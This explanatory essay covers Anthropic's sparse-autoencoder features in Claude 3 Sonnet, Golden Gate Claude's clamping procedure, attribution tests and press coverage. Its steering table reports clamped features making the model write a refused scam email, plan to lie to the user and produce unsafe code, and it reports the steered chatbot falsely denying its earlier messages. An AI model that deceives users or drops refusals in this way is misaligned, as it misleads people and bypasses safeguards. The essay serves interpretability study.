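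The texts came from two public collections, The Pile and Common Crawl, rather than from Anthropic's own training data. They contained no conversations in the format Claude uses, so the pages may poorly represent features that matter mainly in chats. The researchers chose the image examples by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons.

Outsiders could check less here than with the earlier browser. Claude 3 Sonnet was a commercial product, and Anthropic withheld its size and left the units off some graphs. The reader who wrote the comments couldn't find counterparts in the 34M dictionary for many of the paper's features from the 1M dictionary. Another reader thought some probably existed but said nobody could look for them without Anthropic's help.

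The publication also included an interactive map that placed features near each other if their decoder directions were similar. The researchers measured similarity by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. The directions have thousands of dimensions, so the researchers used an algorithm called UMAP to arrange the features in two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together as far as possible.

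Features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park at the southern end of the bridge, were near the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were somewhat further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, were further still. In a blog post about the paper, Anthropic also named nearby features for the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake, and *Vertigo*, Alfred Hitchcock's film set in San Francisco. The features around an immunology feature formed separate groups for weakened immune systems, particular diseases, and vaccines. Features for legal immunity were in the same neighbourhood but well apart from the medical ones.

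The SAE's loss does not reward giving related features similar directions, so the map is some evidence that the model itself arranges concepts this way. But that evidence depends on the labels being right, and the researchers presented selected neighbourhoods rather than a score for the whole dictionary.

The map also shows features splitting as dictionaries grow. The 1M dictionary has one feature for San Francisco in this neighbourhood, the 4M dictionary has two, and the 34M dictionary has eleven more specific ones. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same kind of splitting with base64. The larger dictionaries also contain features with no apparent predecessor, including a group about earthquakes in the 4M and 34M dictionaries that has no nearby counterpart in the 1M dictionary.

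Features that overlap in meaning are also active together. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active feature in the 34M dictionary is the well-known Golden Gate Bridge feature. The next four respond to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. Calling the first feature the model's concept of the bridge leaves out the other four.

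### What the dictionaries left out

To test how complete the dictionaries were, Templeton and colleagues started from lists of known concepts and looked for a feature for each. They gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of each feature. A person then decided whether any of the five explanations specifically named the concept, or part of it, as the main thing the feature responded to.

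Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But in their largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs and none for the other 13 or so.

The researchers checked for features representing between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods. Common concepts almost always had a feature, and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having one if it occurred slightly less than once per *N* tokens, where *N* is the number of live features. For the 34M dictionary, which had 12 million live features, that means slightly less than once per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features.

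The frequencies were approximate because the researchers searched for each name with a space on either side, so the count for the element lead also included the verb. They also couldn't tell whether the frequency that mattered was the one in the SAE's training text or the one in Claude's, since the two were so similar.

The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no feature of its own. In the paper's example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and a feature for places in New York State would together be enough to identify New York City. The boroughs without features could be represented in the same way, but someone searching the dictionary for one of them by name would find no feature for it.

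Nobody knows how many features a complete dictionary would need. In a note in Anthropic's July update, Chris Olah, who leads the company's interpretability research, pointed out that the largest dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, a complete dictionary would need at least a hundred times as many features. Olah compared the missing features to dark matter because many might be too rare for the method ever to find.

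Finding the missing features with a larger dictionary would take a huge amount of computation. If an SAE has to see a concept a fixed number of times to learn it, a dictionary that reaches concepts a hundred times rarer needs a hundred times as many entries and a hundred times as much training data. The computation grows with the product of the two, so it would be about 10,000 times greater. Anthropic said that finding a full set of features with its methods at the time would take far more computation than training Claude 3 Sonnet had.

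### Why a strongly active feature may do little

A dashboard shows how active a feature is. Templeton and colleagues used two unfinished sentences to test whether the most active features on a text are the ones that determine what the model writes next. In one, John says he wants to be alone right now, and the model has to complete "John feels". In the other, the model has to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball.

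The researchers measured a feature's effect directly by ablation. They set the feature to zero at one token, ran the rest of the model, and recorded how much the logit of the expected answer changed relative to that of an alternative, such as "sad" relative to "happy" or "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". This takes a separate run for every active feature at every token.

Attribution is a faster estimate of the same effect. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two logits, then

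$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(\mathbf{x}) \times \left( \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i} \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \Delta \right)$$

As before, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the feature's strength and $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ is its direction. The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}} \Delta$ lists how fast $\Delta$ would change if each number in the residual stream increased slightly. The part in parentheses is therefore the effect of one unit of the feature. Multiplying it by the strength gives the effect of the whole feature, provided the effect stays proportional to the strength. A single backward calculation through the model gives the gradient for all features.

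The formula also shows why a feature's activation strength alone is a poor guide to its attribution. In a made-up example, a feature at strength 10 that shifts $\Delta$ by 0.01 per unit has an attribution of 0.1, while one at strength 1 that shifts it by 0.8 per unit has an attribution of 0.8. The second feature's attribution is eight times as large, but it would appear far lower in a list sorted by activation.

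Across the two sentences, ablation effect had a correlation of about 0.12 with activation and about 0.81 with attribution. Squaring these correlations shows that activation accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in ablation effects and attribution for about 66 percent.

In the Kobe Bryant sentence, the five features with the largest ablation effects on "Sacramento" represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles, and the Los Angeles Lakers, the team he played for. These look like steps toward the answer, but the Lakers feature was the 70th most active across the sentence and the California feature was the 97th. Of the ten features with the largest ablation effects, eight were also among the ten with the highest attributions, while three were among the ten most active.

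The effects also changed when the sentence was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features then had the largest effects on "Boston", and the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. This suggests that the model used the California and Los Angeles features to work out the capital, and that they weren't important merely because they were related to Bryant.

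Two sentences are a small sample, and the researchers described the Bryant example as "somewhat cherry-picked". With other alternatives to "Sacramento", the method found vaguer features, related to trivia questions or geography in general. On some other prompts, it found mostly features for the words of the prompt or for the answer, with no interesting steps between them. The researchers suspected that in those cases the model did most of the computation before or after the middle layer.

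Features seem to matter on average. When Anthropic set features to zero or doubled them in the four-layer model mentioned earlier, the model's predictions worsened more than they did after comparable random changes. But this doesn't show which features matter in a particular answer, and reading dashboards may not help much to find them.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes two features, A and B, that looked alike but had different effects. They came from a cross-layer transcoder, a related kind of dictionary. Both had similar top examples about the colour green, promoted similar words, and were active on the same token when the model had to name the colour of grass. Suppressing B changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing A had no effect. A fed into features for the codes that represent colours on web pages. When the question asked for the code for green, suppressing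 A changed the answer to the code for blue.

The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked it to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change a particular answer. They scored the rank of the correct feature from 0 for first place to 1 for last, so random guessing would average 0.5. With only the top-activating examples, the usual contents of a dashboard, Claude scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words that each feature promotes and the later features it feeds into improved the score to 0.355. The sample was small, and the researchers chose the groups to be difficult.

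### The limits the researchers stated

Templeton and colleagues regarded it as a basic problem that they had no list of Claude 3 Sonnet's true features to compare with their own. They relied instead on the training loss, which combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty. They thought the loss was a useful stand-in for interpretability, but they couldn't say how best to balance its two terms or how to tell whether a balance was right. A dictionary with a lower loss could still be a worse description of the model.

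The researchers thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, even in the single layer they studied. After finding features, they would still have to explain how the model combines them, including what its attention layers do. They were "pretty persuaded" that superposition was a useful theory, but acknowledged that it had not been tested much.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" makes its most cautious claims about safety. The dictionaries contained features for deception, flattery, power-seeking, biological weapons and software flaws, and clamping some of them changed the model's behaviour to match their labels. There was also some evidence from the model's ordinary operation, without clamping. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, the feature with the highest attribution for the word "cannot" in the refusal was one that responds to texts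 about drugs, violence and other harms.

The researchers weren't surprised to find such features, because Claude was trained on many stories about betrayal and killer robots, and it must represent harmful requests in order to refuse them. When they asked it questions such as "How do you feel?", the active features included one for artificial intelligence that escapes human control and threatens humanity. They warned that this was not evidence of malicious goals, since the model might use the same feature to explain that it is harmless.

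"Scaling Monosemanticity" states that the work did not show any feature to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be. The researchers hoped to test in future whether suppressing certain features would give high assurance that Claude could not help anyone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That would require knowing that no other feature, and nothing in the reconstruction error, could enable the same help.

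## How Golden Gate Claude worked and what it showed

"Scaling Monosemanticity" showed steering only through its printed examples. On 23 May 2024, two days after the paper came out, Anthropic put a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet online, and the public could ask it anything.

### Twenty-four hours on claude.ai

Visitors to claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, opened Golden Gate Claude by clicking a small picture of the bridge. A notice under every reply warned them not to expect "reasonable" responses. Besides the example about spending $10, Anthropic said that the chatbot answered a request for a love story with a tale about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic also said that if a user asked the chatbot what it imagined it looked like, it would likely say the Golden Gate Bridge.

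Users soon posted conversations of their own. In a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) described asking the model for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", to suit the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". He also asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels. The ingredients included a box of Golden Gate Bridge bricks and a gallon of seawater, and one step was to cross above the bridge by hot air balloon or helicopter. But the reply was still laid out as a recipe, with quantities and numbered steps, and included melting the chocolate over low heat.

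*golden gate claude, round 1* (riceissa, 2024) records a longer conversation. When riceissa asked the chatbot who it was, it correctly replied that it was Claude, an AI made by Anthropic, and added that it was fascinated by the bridge. It then denied being obsessed and denied having mentioned the bridge in its first message, saying it had "only described views of the iconic bridge".

Next, riceissa proposed a game in which the chatbot had to avoid mentioning the bridge or San Francisco for ten replies. It lost three rounds. In the second, it refused to give its location because that "would involve discussing the iconic bridge", then offered hints about a bright orange colour and churning fog. After the third, it said it might as well embrace the subject.

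People tend to post the strangest replies they get, so the posted conversations don't show what a typical one was like. Anthropic wrote that replies to most queries mentioned the bridge, but gave no figures. Willison noted that the chatbot disappeared about 24 hours after its release.

### The clamping procedure

An appendix to the paper explains how Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature. Anthropic presented the public chatbot as the same technique, so the steps were presumably the same:

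1. The first half of the model processes the text as usual, which gives a residual stream vector $\mathbf{x}$ at every token.
2. The SAE computes its reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and the program stores the error, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
3. The program replaces the bridge feature's strength with a fixed value, *c*, and rebuilds the reconstruction. It leaves the strengths of all the other features unchanged.
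4. It adds the original error back and passes the result, $\mathbf{x}'$, to the second half of the model.
5. The model produces a token, which joins the text, and the process repeats.

The edit applies at every token, including those of the user's question and of the chatbot's own earlier replies.

The procedure reduces to a short formula. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, and let $f(\mathbf{x})$ be its current strength, measured along that direction. The reconstruction contains the bridge feature's contribution, $f(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}$. Step 3 takes this out and puts in $c\,\mathbf{d}$:

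$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}} - f(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d} + c\,\mathbf{d}$$

Step 4 adds the error. The two copies of $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ cancel, leaving

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \big(c - f(\mathbf{x})\big)\,\mathbf{d}$$

So clamping moves the vector along one direction by the difference between the feature's target and current strengths. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, gives a formula for the same operation, where *c* is a steering factor multiplied by the feature's observed maximum. Researchers still use the procedure, for example in *Steering LLMs?* (2026).

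### Two tokens worked through

The invented dictionary from the first section has three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.6, −0.8). Suppose C is the bridge feature, its highest observed strength is 2.5, and the clamp is 10 times that, so *c* = 25. The table shows one token where C is off and one where it is at its maximum.

| | C is off | C is on |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector **x** | (3, 1) | (−1.8, −2.4) |
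| Strength of C | 0 | 2.5 |
| Reconstruction | (2.5, 0.5) | (−1.5, −2) |
| Error | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.3, −0.4) |
| Reconstruction with C at 25 | (−12.5, −19.5) | (−15, −20) |
| Final vector **x′**, with the error added back | (−12, −19) | (−15.3, −20.4) |

The formula gives the same results directly. For the first token, it adds 25 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−15, −20) to (3, 1). For the second, C already has a strength of 2.5, so the formula adds only 22.5 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−13.5, −18).

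The original vectors are about 145 degrees apart. After clamping, they are less than 5 degrees apart, because the added piece is much larger than the original vectors. This two-dimensional example exaggerates the effect. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a vector has far more numbers and contains many other active features, so one clamped feature makes up a smaller share of it. But clamping still makes every token's vector more like the vector for a mention of the bridge.

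That may explain a user's complaint, collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* (2024), that the chatbot misread questions as well as steering toward its topic. The edit also applies to the tokens of the question, so the second half of the model works from an altered version of what the user asked.

Golden Gate Claude's own replies probably strengthened the effect. Once a reply mentions the bridge, the mention becomes part of the input for later tokens, and even an unsteered model tends to stay on topic. The start of a reply to an unrelated question, such as the first name on the pelican list, is therefore the clearest evidence of steering.

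### One direction out of 34 million

The formula contains no other feature because the rest of the dictionary cancels out. Where the bridge feature is off, the formula reduces to $\mathbf{x} + c\,\mathbf{d}$. Where it is on, the only other quantity involved is the feature's strength, which the encoder computes using only that feature's template and bias.

Golden Gate Claude would have given the same replies if the other 33,554,431 entries in the dictionary had been replaced with random directions after training. Those entries had mattered during training, because the SAE learned all its directions together, but users could not test whether they were meaningful by talking to the chatbot.

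Anthropic added the reconstruction error back to the edited reconstruction. Without it, every reply would have depended on how well the whole dictionary described the model, and the chatbot would probably have been worse at everything. Keeping the error made sense for studying one feature, because it avoided mixing that feature's effect with damage from an imperfect reconstruction. But it also hid the dictionary's gaps from the people trying the chatbot.

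### How far the researchers turned features up

Templeton and colleagues found that interesting results typically required values outside a feature's observed range. They usually tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum, and the value needed varied by feature. These are some of the examples they published:

| Feature | Clamp, as a multiple of the maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | The model identifies itself as the bridge |
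| Scam emails | 10 | It writes a scam email in reply to a request that it otherwise refuses |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | It mentions a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't |
| Addition in code | 5 | It gives 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2 |
| Secrecy | 5 | It plans to lie to the user |
| Code errors | 3 | It reports an error in correct code |
| AI assistants | −2 | It calls itself a person |
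| Code errors | −5 | It ignores a bug and gives the output that correct code would have produced |

The researchers guessed, plausibly, that large values were necessary because they were changing only one feature at a time. In ordinary text, a feature is usually active alongside several related ones, as the bridge feature is when the bridge's name appears. A feature clamped on its own may have to be much stronger to match the group's usual effect.

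At around 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely. The worked example suggests that this is because, as *c* grows, the added piece overwhelms the rest of the vector, including the information about what the user asked and what the model has written so far. Many transformers also rescale the vector to a standard size before each layer processes it, which would shrink the rest further.

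Clamping a feature to −5 times its maximum strength subtracts a large multiple of its direction from every vector, including those where the feature was already off. The encoder never produces a negative strength, so a negative clamp takes the model further from its normal operation than a high positive one.

Neither the paper nor Anthropic's announcement gives the setting used for the public chatbot. Accounts sometimes assume it was 10, as in the paper, but that value comes from an experiment published before the chatbot existed. Users couldn't change the setting, though one person Mowshowitz quotes wished for a slider.

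The replies don't settle the question either. In the paper's example, the model said it was the bridge, whereas riceissa's chatbot said its name was Claude and described itself as an AI without a physical form. Anthropic may have chosen a lower value for the public version, perhaps to keep conversations coherent. But a differently worded question or chance could also explain the difference, since a chatbot's replies are partly random.

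### Was it different from prompting and fine-tuning?

Anthropic called clamping "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations, and contrasted it with two familiar ways of changing a model's behaviour. One is to ask for the behaviour in words, often in a system prompt, which is text that the company adds to every conversation. The other is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on new examples.

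Clamping does work by a different mechanism from prompting. A prompt adds tokens to the text the model reads, and the model can repeat them, follow them or give priority to something the user says later. Clamping adds no text, so when riceissa asked why the chatbot kept mentioning the bridge, it had no instruction to cite. It attributed the mentions to an "illusion". Asking it to stop didn't help, because the clamp applied at every token whatever the user wrote.

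But users couldn't have confirmed from the replies that Anthropic was changing activations. A hidden prompt telling Claude to bring up the bridge constantly, deny doing so and fail at any attempt to stop could have produced a similar conversation. The evidence comes from Anthropic's description of the method and from the paper. Later in 2024, researchers began to address a separate question by measuring how well steering works compared with prompting.

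Clamping is less different from fine-tuning than it seems. The bridge feature is off on nearly all tokens in ordinary conversation, and on each of those tokens clamping adds the same vector, $c\,\mathbf{d}$. A layer can include a constant that it adds to every input, so an engineer could build an almost identical chatbot by writing this vector permanently into the model's weights. Training can also produce such a vector. In a study by Wang and colleagues, cited in Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), a model learned to favour risky choices through a steering vector alone.

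The main differences are how Anthropic found the vector and how easily it could undo the change. The researchers needed no examples of a chatbot obsessed with a bridge. The SAE had already found the direction in ordinary text, so they only had to choose its strength. Removing the clamp restored the original model exactly. It is also much harder to say what has changed after ordinary fine-tuning, which can alter every weight a little.

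Anthropic's word "precise" describes the edit better than its effects. One direction and one number specify the edit completely, but because the dictionary's directions overlap, a large move along one is also a move along others. Suppose a second feature has the same maximum as the bridge feature, and their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2. Clamping the bridge feature at 10 times its maximum then adds twice the second feature's maximum along the second direction, even though step 3 left that feature's strength unchanged.

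Features with similar meanings tend to have similar directions, so the clamp probably also pushed the vectors toward the features for Alcatraz and the Presidio. Clamping can also hide unrelated features. In the two-number example, A had a strength of 2.5 on the first token, but applying the encoder to the clamped vector (−12, −19) would give A a strength of 0.

A surgical change should also leave the model's other behaviour intact. The public version of Golden Gate Claude changed a precise quantity, but the effects on its behaviour were not precise. Its recipe called for bricks and seawater, and it gave a false account of its own earlier messages. Anthropic had warned that the chatbot might behave in unexpected and "even jarring" ways, and a weaker clamp might have done less damage.

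### What the replies are evidence for

The replies support one causal claim well, that pushing Claude 3 Sonnet's activations along this direction makes it write about the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature's name didn't guarantee this, because the researchers had based the name on the texts that activated the feature, not on its effects. When they turned the feature up in conversations where it would normally have been off, the output matched the name.

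The match was also fairly specific. The replies mentioned fog, orange paint, suspension cables, the toll and the bay, not bridges in general. The hints about orange and fog in riceissa's game are especially useful evidence because, if the direction merely raised the probability of the words "Golden Gate", a chatbot trying to avoid those words would have had no reason to describe the bridge. This suggests that the direction functions in the later layers as something closer to the idea of the bridge itself, although the evidence comes from only one conversation.

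The public version let users ask their own questions, so it showed the feature's effect on a wider range of topics than the paper's single printed example. The bridge turned up in answers about pets, snacks and the chatbot's identity. But Anthropic chose the feature from a set that the researchers had picked for being easy to interpret, so the result doesn't show how many of the millions of other features would work as well.

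It also leaves open whether anyone needed an SAE to find such a direction. Steering with vectors from other sources was already established, and Templeton and colleagues tried a simple version on seven other features. They averaged the model's activations on one or two examples with the concept, subtracted the average for one or two examples without it, and added multiples of the difference to the model's activations, adjusting the size by hand.

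This simple vector worked about as well as the dictionary feature for two of the seven features, gender bias and agreement. For the other five, including secrecy and code errors, only the dictionary feature was useful. The comparison favoured the dictionary because it included only features for which steering had already succeeded. The researchers also expected that other methods might do as well or better with more examples. They saw the dictionary as mainly useful for finding directions nobody had thought to look for.

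The replies provide little evidence about the feature's role at normal strength. Setting the feature to 10 times its maximum puts the model in a state that the researchers never observed in the SAE's training data. The layers after the middle one are also not linear, so an effect at 10 times the maximum doesn't imply a tenth of that effect at the maximum. Claude might need the feature to answer an ordinary question about the bridge, or it might rely mostly on other features. Ablating the feature in such conversations would show which questions the model gets wrong without it.

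The demonstrations show even less about **removing a behaviour**. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the same techniques could change the strength of features related to dangerous code, criminal activity or deception, and that with more research this could help make models safer. Safety work would often aim to turn a feature off, which is harder than turning one up because other features or the reconstruction error may still allow the same behaviour.

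Setting *c* to zero in the formula shows another difficulty:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - f(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}$$

If the feature is off, $f(\mathbf{x})$ is zero and the vector doesn't change. In a July 2024 test, Anthropic found that three of the paper's showcase features stayed off in most passages about their topics. If a feature for a dangerous topic were off as often in conversations about that topic, turning it off would do nothing in most of them.

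A negative clamp avoids this problem because it changes every vector whether or not the feature is on, but that means it also affects every harmless conversation. The paper includes some successes with negative clamps, such as the ignored bug in the table. With a small change to that prompt, the model rewrote the code without the bug. The researchers called that result "somewhat delicate" because it depended on details of the prompt. A safeguard would have to work even on prompts written to get around it.

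### Could a steered model notice?

In riceissa's conversation, the chatbot denied that anything was unusual, but with another user it seemed to correct itself. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* quotes that second conversation, in which the user asked for an apple pie recipe without the bridge. The first few steps were normal, but after 30 minutes of baking "the iconic orange bridge" came into view, and the next paragraph began "Whoops, let me start over". According to Transformer, replies like this led Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, to wonder whether a model could also detect the internal cause of its odd behaviour.

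The apple pie reply doesn't show whether the model could detect its unusual internal state, because the model had already written about the bridge before it apologized, and any reader could have spotted the mistake in the text. In his October 2025 study, Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model reported an unusual internal state before its own writing could have revealed it.

Lindsey told various Claude models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, added a vector for a concept such as "betrayal" to the residual stream, and asked whether they noticed anything. He made most of the vectors by comparing the model's activations on prompts about different words, without using an SAE. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20 percent of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. Anthropic's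 production models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

Golden Gate Claude had no such explanation of what might be happening to it. When Lindsey left the explanation out and asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the detection test on large open models and found that the models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete things.

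## How Anthropic, the press and critics described the results

Anthropic described the Claude 3 Sonnet features in a paper for researchers, a blog post called "Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model" for general readers, and a two-page memo for policymakers. In their acknowledgements, Templeton and colleagues thank the company's communications team for supporting the "public scientific communication" of the work and its policy team for helping with the memo. They single out Stuart Ritchie from the communications side, who also reviewed a draft of the paper. Such involvement is normal for research at a company, but it means that Anthropic had thought about how to present the results before any journalist wrote about them.

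### Anthropic's own words

In the blog post, Anthropic announced "a significant advance" and wrote that it had identified how Claude Sonnet represents millions of concepts. It twice called the work the "first ever detailed look" inside a modern, production-grade language model. The researchers had millions of dictionary entries, but they had examined only a few dozen closely and scored random samples automatically. The phrase "millions of concepts" therefore assumes that the remaining entries correspond to concepts as well as the ones they checked.

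Anthropic was more careful elsewhere in the post. It described the result as a "rough conceptual map" of the model's states halfway through its computation, and explained that having a feature for flattery doesn't mean Claude will flatter anyone. The post ends with three unsolved problems. The researchers had found only a small subset of what the model had learned, and finding the rest would be too expensive. They didn't yet know how the model used the features, and they still had to show that the safety-related ones could improve safety.

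The boldest inference in the post comes from steering. Changing a feature changed Claude's behaviour to match, so Anthropic concluded that the features were "likely to be a faithful part" of how the model represents the world. Steering supports a narrower claim, that pushing the activations in a particular direction has a particular effect. Templeton and colleagues are more cautious in the abstract of the version posted in May 2026, where they acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for judging whether the features "faithfully capture model computations".

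The post also simplifies what a feature is. Anthropic wrote that every feature is a combination of neurons, and that it measured the distance between features by which neurons appeared in them. But the SAEs broke down activations in the residual stream, whose individual numbers aren't neurons, and Anthropic measured distance by the angle between two features' directions. The simplification does little harm, but it probably explains why so many news articles called features groups of neurons.

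The memo made stronger claims than the post. Gizmodo quotes a passage in which the researchers say they could "begin to understand model behavior by seeing which features respond" to an input, and that this gave insight into the model's "reasoning". The paper's own ablation tests are evidence against this, because a feature's activity predicted its effect on the answer very poorly.

*Unlocking AI understanding*, an undated Anthropic information sheet for businesses, describes Golden Gate Claude as a demonstration that changing very specific features can have a big impact. It lists possible future benefits for companies, including more precise control, warnings about deceptive models, and an "audit trail" showing how a model produced a particular output. The audit trail was the furthest from anything in the paper, since it would require knowing which features in every layer caused a given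 output and what the reconstruction error contributed.

The sheet also lists "hesitation detection" and "competing tradeoffs" as concepts that the model understands, but these look like labels for individual features, and such labels can be wrong.

### The New York Times, Wired and TIME

Three major publications covered the paper on the day it came out, with interviews presumably done in advance. The New York Times had the most modest headline, which The Star kept for its reprint, *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious* (2024). The reprint added a photo caption in which the researchers "claim to have found clues". The headline of Levy's Wired article, *AI Is a Black Box* (2024), continued "Anthropic Figured Out a Way to Look Inside", though the line below it said only that the researchers had "caught a glimpse". The headline of Perrigo's TIME article, *No One Truly Knows How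 AI Systems Work* (2024), ended conditionally with "A New Discovery Could Change That".

Perrigo wrote that Anthropic had announced a breakthrough, and Roose (2024), in the Times article *Artificial intelligence black boxes just got a little less mysterious*, referred to what the researchers "called a major breakthrough". That word was stronger than any Anthropic used in its post, where it described the work as an advance, a discovery and a milestone. Perhaps someone used the word in an interview.

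Each article also explained the work with a comparison, either its own or someone else's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Perrigo that the company was starting to make progress on "an X-ray, or an MRI" of a model, which he likened to scanning a brain instead of interviewing someone. The comparison describes the aim fairly, because talking to a model can't rule out that it is hiding something, and examining its activations might. But an MRI scan covers the whole organ, while the dictionaries covered one layer, with an error of up to 35 percent. Radiologists also know what a healthy organ looks like, and nobody has an equivalent reference for a model.

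Levy compared the millions of features to a Rosetta Stone for decoding Claude. This comparison is less apt because Claude's activations have no parallel text. The Rosetta Stone carried the same text in a language scholars could already read, so they could check a proposed translation. Templeton and colleagues regarded the lack of such a text for Claude as one of their basic problems.

Levy also called steering a kind of brain surgery, but the changes the researchers made inside the model were temporary. Quanta Magazine (2025) later used the comparison more accurately, for edits to a model's parameters, and described edits to its activations as temporary. It also warned that a complete record of parameters and activations doesn't "add up to an explanation" and is little help in predicting how a model will respond to new prompts.

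All three articles included substantial caveats. Chris Olah told the Times that interpretability was still far from solved, and Anthropic's researchers told Levy that they hadn't solved the black box problem. Perrigo reported that the millions of features found were nowhere near the likely total, and that finding all of them would take more computation than training Claude had. He also reported that the researchers still didn't know whether the safety features could reliably make a model safer.

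### Checking the articles against the paper

The table compares some specific claims in these articles with what Templeton and colleagues reported.

| Claim | Source | What the paper supports |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers found roughly 10 million features | Roose | About 11.7 million live features in the largest dictionary, or 15.5 million across all three |
| One feature was active whenever Claude was asked to talk about San Francisco | Roose | The researchers mostly tested whether the topic was present when a feature fired, not the reverse |
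| Suppressing the "unsafe code" feature made Claude write harmless code | Perrigo | Claude already wrote safe code without steering, and raising the feature made the code unsafe |
| Suppressing features for bias, fraud, toxic speech and manipulation changed the model's behaviour | Perrigo | The steering examples for such topics mostly raised the feature |
| The work proves that interpretability is useful for AI safety | Perrigo, describing Olah's view | The work doesn't show that any feature is useful for safety |
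| One has to look for a feature to find it | David Bau, in Levy | Training needs no list of concepts, but the researchers mostly found safety features by searching for them |

The figure of 10 million is a reasonable rounding for the largest dictionary. Some coverage also gave a figure of 17 million, which is more than the 15.5 million live features in all three dictionaries combined. That combined total counts many concepts more than once, because all three dictionaries describe the same layer.

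The most consequential error is in Perrigo's account of the unsafe code feature. When the researchers clamped this feature at five times its maximum, Claude wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, so copying the text would overwrite neighbouring memory. The program also failed to release memory it no longer needed. Without steering, Claude made neither mistake. The experiment turned safe code into unsafe code, but Perrigo's readers would have come away thinking that the researchers could also turn unsafe code into safe code.

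The result in the paper closest to Perrigo's version involved a different feature, the one for code errors. Clamping it to a negative value led the model to rewrite a program without its bug, which was not a security flaw. Perrigo attributed his version to the researchers, so it may have come from an interview or the memo rather than a misreading of the paper. Either way, it gave the impression that the researchers had already shown they could reliably remove a harmful behaviour, which is what safety work most needs.

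Roose's "whenever" is a smaller mistake with a similar effect. It suggests that a topic is absent when its feature is inactive, but Anthropic's sensitivity test contradicted this two months later.

Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, was enthusiastic about the work but thought the picture was bound to be incomplete. His remark about having to look for a feature combines learning features with finding the interesting ones. An SAE learns its directions without anyone naming a concept in advance, and *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* counts this as one of the method's main advantages, because it can reveal things nobody expected. But a person still has to notice the interesting features among millions. The researchers mainly wrote prompts about a topic and checked which features responded, so in practice they did look for most of what they reported.

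Searching for a feature also doesn't guarantee finding it, as the missing London boroughs show. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* calls a feature that someone names before searching for it a "called-shot" feature, and argues that Anthropic's paper contains ample evidence that SAEs fail to find many of them. For safety, this limitation is more serious than the one Bau raised, because an auditor would usually start with a list of particular dangers.

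### What two newspapers kept and cut

The Times sells its articles to other newspapers, which shorten them. Two Indian newspapers printed versions of Roose's article that leave quite different impressions.

Deccan Herald kept Olah's statement that interpretability was far from solved and his estimate that the largest models probably contain billions of features. It also kept the cautions that finding all the features would be too expensive for all but the richest companies, that knowing them all still wouldn't explain how the model works, and that nothing guaranteed companies would use the knowledge to make their systems safer. Business Standard cut all of this but kept Olah's excitement, and it added a box headed "Cracking the code", which ends with the researchers' belief that AI firms could control their models more effectively.

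One of Business Standard's cuts introduced an error. According to the longer version, other researchers had found similar patterns in small and medium-sized models, and Anthropic's team was among the first to apply the techniques to a full-size one. Business Standard dropped both mentions of size, so it told readers that Anthropic was among the first to apply the techniques at all, although several groups had already done so.

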